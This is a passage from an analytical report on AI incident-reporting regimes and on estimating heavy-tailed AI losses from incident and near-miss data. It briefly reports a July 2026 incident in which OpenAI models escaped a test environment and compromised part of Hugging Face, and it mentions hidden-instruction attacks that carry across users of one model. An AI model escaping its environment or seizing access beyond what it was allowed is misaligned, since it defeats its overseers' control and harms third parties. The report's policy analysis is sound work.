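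It is less clear when useful data will arrive. The amending regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law site, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their main requirements. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in sensitive uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation did not postpone the reporting duty in Article 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats that duty as in force since 2 August 2026 for providers of AI in many regulated products. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and few systems will count as high-risk until the classification rules take effect, so we expect few reports before December 2027.

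Even then, most systems already on the market will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so early reports will mostly describe newer systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission had not published its final guidance on Article 73 when the amendments became law in July. Mengesha and colleagues add that no authority has a mandate to combine the reports or publish them.

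### State laws and vehicle reports in the United States

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. A decade of these reports might still contain too few losses to fit any curve, because the law covers few developers and sets high thresholds. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Some other incidents also qualify, such as a loss of control that injures someone. Reports must include the date and a short description of the incident, but need not include a loss amount.

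New York's RAISE Act follows in 2027 and is similarly narrow. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that, according to CSIS, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Faster reports help authorities respond, but an amount estimated after three days will probably need correcting.

Reports on automated vehicles are much closer to what an analyst needs. California records miles driven as well as collisions, so researchers can calculate a collision rate. The federal road safety regulator's Standing General Order, as amended in June 2025, includes a $1,000 threshold for crashes of fully automated vehicles that cause only property damage. Analysts can learn little about AI losses in general from either source, because a single collision damages a few vehicles and injures a limited number of people, while a fault in software shared by thousands of companies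 has no such limit.

### Voluntary reports and pooled losses

CSIS proposes an incident database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with two tracks. In the first, companies would voluntarily submit anonymised reports of routine incidents in return for confidentiality and some protection from enforcement. NIST could start this track without new legislation. The second track would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. It would probably need a law to set the reporting threshold and deadline and to protect the reports from disclosure in court.

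The model for the voluntary track is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has run since 1976 and receives tens of thousands of reports a year. CSIS expects such reports to let actuaries estimate how often AI incidents happen, but we doubt the voluntary track could do this alone. Actuaries cannot turn a count into a rate without knowing what share of incidents companies report, and removing names makes it harder to match reports of the same event. The mandatory track would be more useful for estimating the tail, provided its threshold is a fixed amount of harm.

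CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software vulnerabilities, because an attacker gains nothing from learning that a chatbot invented a medical code. This is true of ordinary mistakes but less convincing for attacks that use hidden instructions, since the same instructions may work against every company that uses the same model.

Insurers could pool their claims data. Trout and colleagues recommend a shared database with a standard classification of incidents, modelled on CyberAcuView, a similar project for cyber insurance. Claims already include amounts, limits and deductibles. The pooled data would still leave out uninsured losses and those that insurers file under other names.

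Bank loss data is an example of a more complete record. The Basel Committee's international standards generally require large banks to record operational losses above €20,000, such as those from fraud and system failures, with dates and any money recovered. Such rules remove several of the errors in the table of fields, but they do not guarantee a clear answer, since the published tail indices for bank losses mentioned earlier lie on both sides of 1.

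| Scheme | What triggers a report | Loss amount | Amount of use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Serious harm, defined by type | Not required by the article | Not required by the article | Few reports likely before December 2027 |
| California, SB 53 | Mostly injury, death or catastrophic risk | Not required | Not required | In force |
| California vehicle tests | Any collision | No dollar total | Miles driven | In use |
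| NIST database | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Not yet defined | Proposal |
| Pooled AI insurance claims | A claim under a policy | Yes, up to the limit | Not yet defined | Proposal |
| Bank operational losses | Loss above €20,000 | Yes | Size of the bank's business | In use |

Our first addition to the AI schemes would be mandatory reporting of every loss above a fixed amount, perhaps $1 million, with bounds on the size of the loss and an update a year later. Companies might reasonably object to the cost and the risk of lawsuits. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems rarely succeed at both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible, because fear of fines discourages reports. A statistical agency that cannot share individual reports with regulators might therefore get more complete data than a regulator would.

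### Near misses

Wei and Heim distinguish harm events from near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they could provide evidence about the tail sooner, but an analyst has to estimate how much harm each one could have caused.

Suppose researchers find a critical flaw in software that runs most websites, and news of it leaks before every operator has installed the fix. Some operators take their sites offline for a few days, but nobody exploits the flaw on a large scale.

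The flaw still causes losses, including the cost of emergency work and of sites going offline, and these belong in a record of actual losses. The damage that attackers could have done belongs in a separate record that gives the assumed sequence of events, its probability, a range for the loss, and who made the estimate and when. The range could follow the method that Mengesha and colleagues use for uncertain quantities, which gives a median and a factor u, so that the 95% interval runs from the median divided by u to the median times u. They decline to give an estimate if experts' plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. That rule seems sensible here too, although it would prevent estimates for many potential catastrophes.

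Mixing potential and actual losses can badly distort a severity estimate. Suppose experts decide that a near miss had a 2% chance of causing a $10 billion loss. The 100 losses in the sample report average about $8 million. Adding the $10 billion as if it had happened raises the average to about $107 million. Adding 2% of it, or $200 million, distorts the average less, but it records a loss that nobody suffered and hides how large the potential loss was. Either way, the analyst may count the same risk twice, because a curve fitted to actual losses already includes some probability of a $10 billion loss.

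Near misses can help estimate the tail before any catastrophe happens, if the analyst has a model of how harm spreads. In the earlier cascade example, an accident passes each safety barrier one time in five, and each stage makes the damage ten times larger, which gives a tail index of 0.70. Suppose 500 accidents reach the first barrier and 100 get past it. The 95% interval for the chance of passing is 16.5% to 23.5%, so the interval for the tail index is only 0.63 to 0.78. But this estimate assumes that later barriers work as well as the first, and they may not if the same flaw affects all of them.

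Current laws cover AI near misses poorly. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The EU's code of practice allows them five days for a cybersecurity breach and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that no deadline clearly applies when a model behaves in unintended ways without measurable harm. OpenAI did report that case, but a record that relies on voluntary reports will be incomplete.

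Another gap is incidents caused by models that are not on the market. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was unreleased, but the duties in Article 55 of the EU AI Act begin when a company places a model on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls for better information-sharing requirements. Incidents during internal tests matter for estimating the tail because the newest and most capable models may cause them.

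### When the risk changes faster than the record grows

The sample sizes above assume that old incidents are as informative as new ones, but AI incidents become less informative with age as models improve, companies give them more authority, and defences change. Suppose an analyst halves the weight of an incident for each year of its age. If 20 losses a year exceed the threshold, the weighted record is worth at most about 58 equally weighted losses, however many years it covers. With a true index of 1.1, the 95% interval would never get narrower than about 0.8 to 1.4. Excluding 1 would take about 160 losses above the threshold every year.

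A halving every year may be too slow, since Trout and colleagues expect loss data to become outdated within months. They suggest that insurers replace some claims data with performance tests, which testers can repeat for each new model. Tests can show that a model deletes the wrong files less often than its predecessor, but they are less useful for estimating severity, which also depends on backups, how quickly people notice a failure, and how many companies use the same model.

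No number of ordinary incidents can show that an unprecedented one won't happen. If a certain kind of catastrophe has never occurred in 50 years, and the risk stayed constant, we can be 95% confident only that its average rate is below about one every 17 years. Recording 10,000 small incidents over those years instead of 100 would not change that figure unless the analyst assumed a curve that links small incidents to the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the 50-year record is compatible with an expected loss of anywhere from zero to $60 billion a year.

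Data on exposure can narrow part of this range before a disaster happens, because expected annual harm under a power law can depend heavily on the assumed maximum loss. Records of how many companies depend on one model, how much money its agents can move and how quickly operators can stop them would help show which maximum is realistic. Similarly, a count of Yahoo's accounts would have helped show how large a data breach could be.
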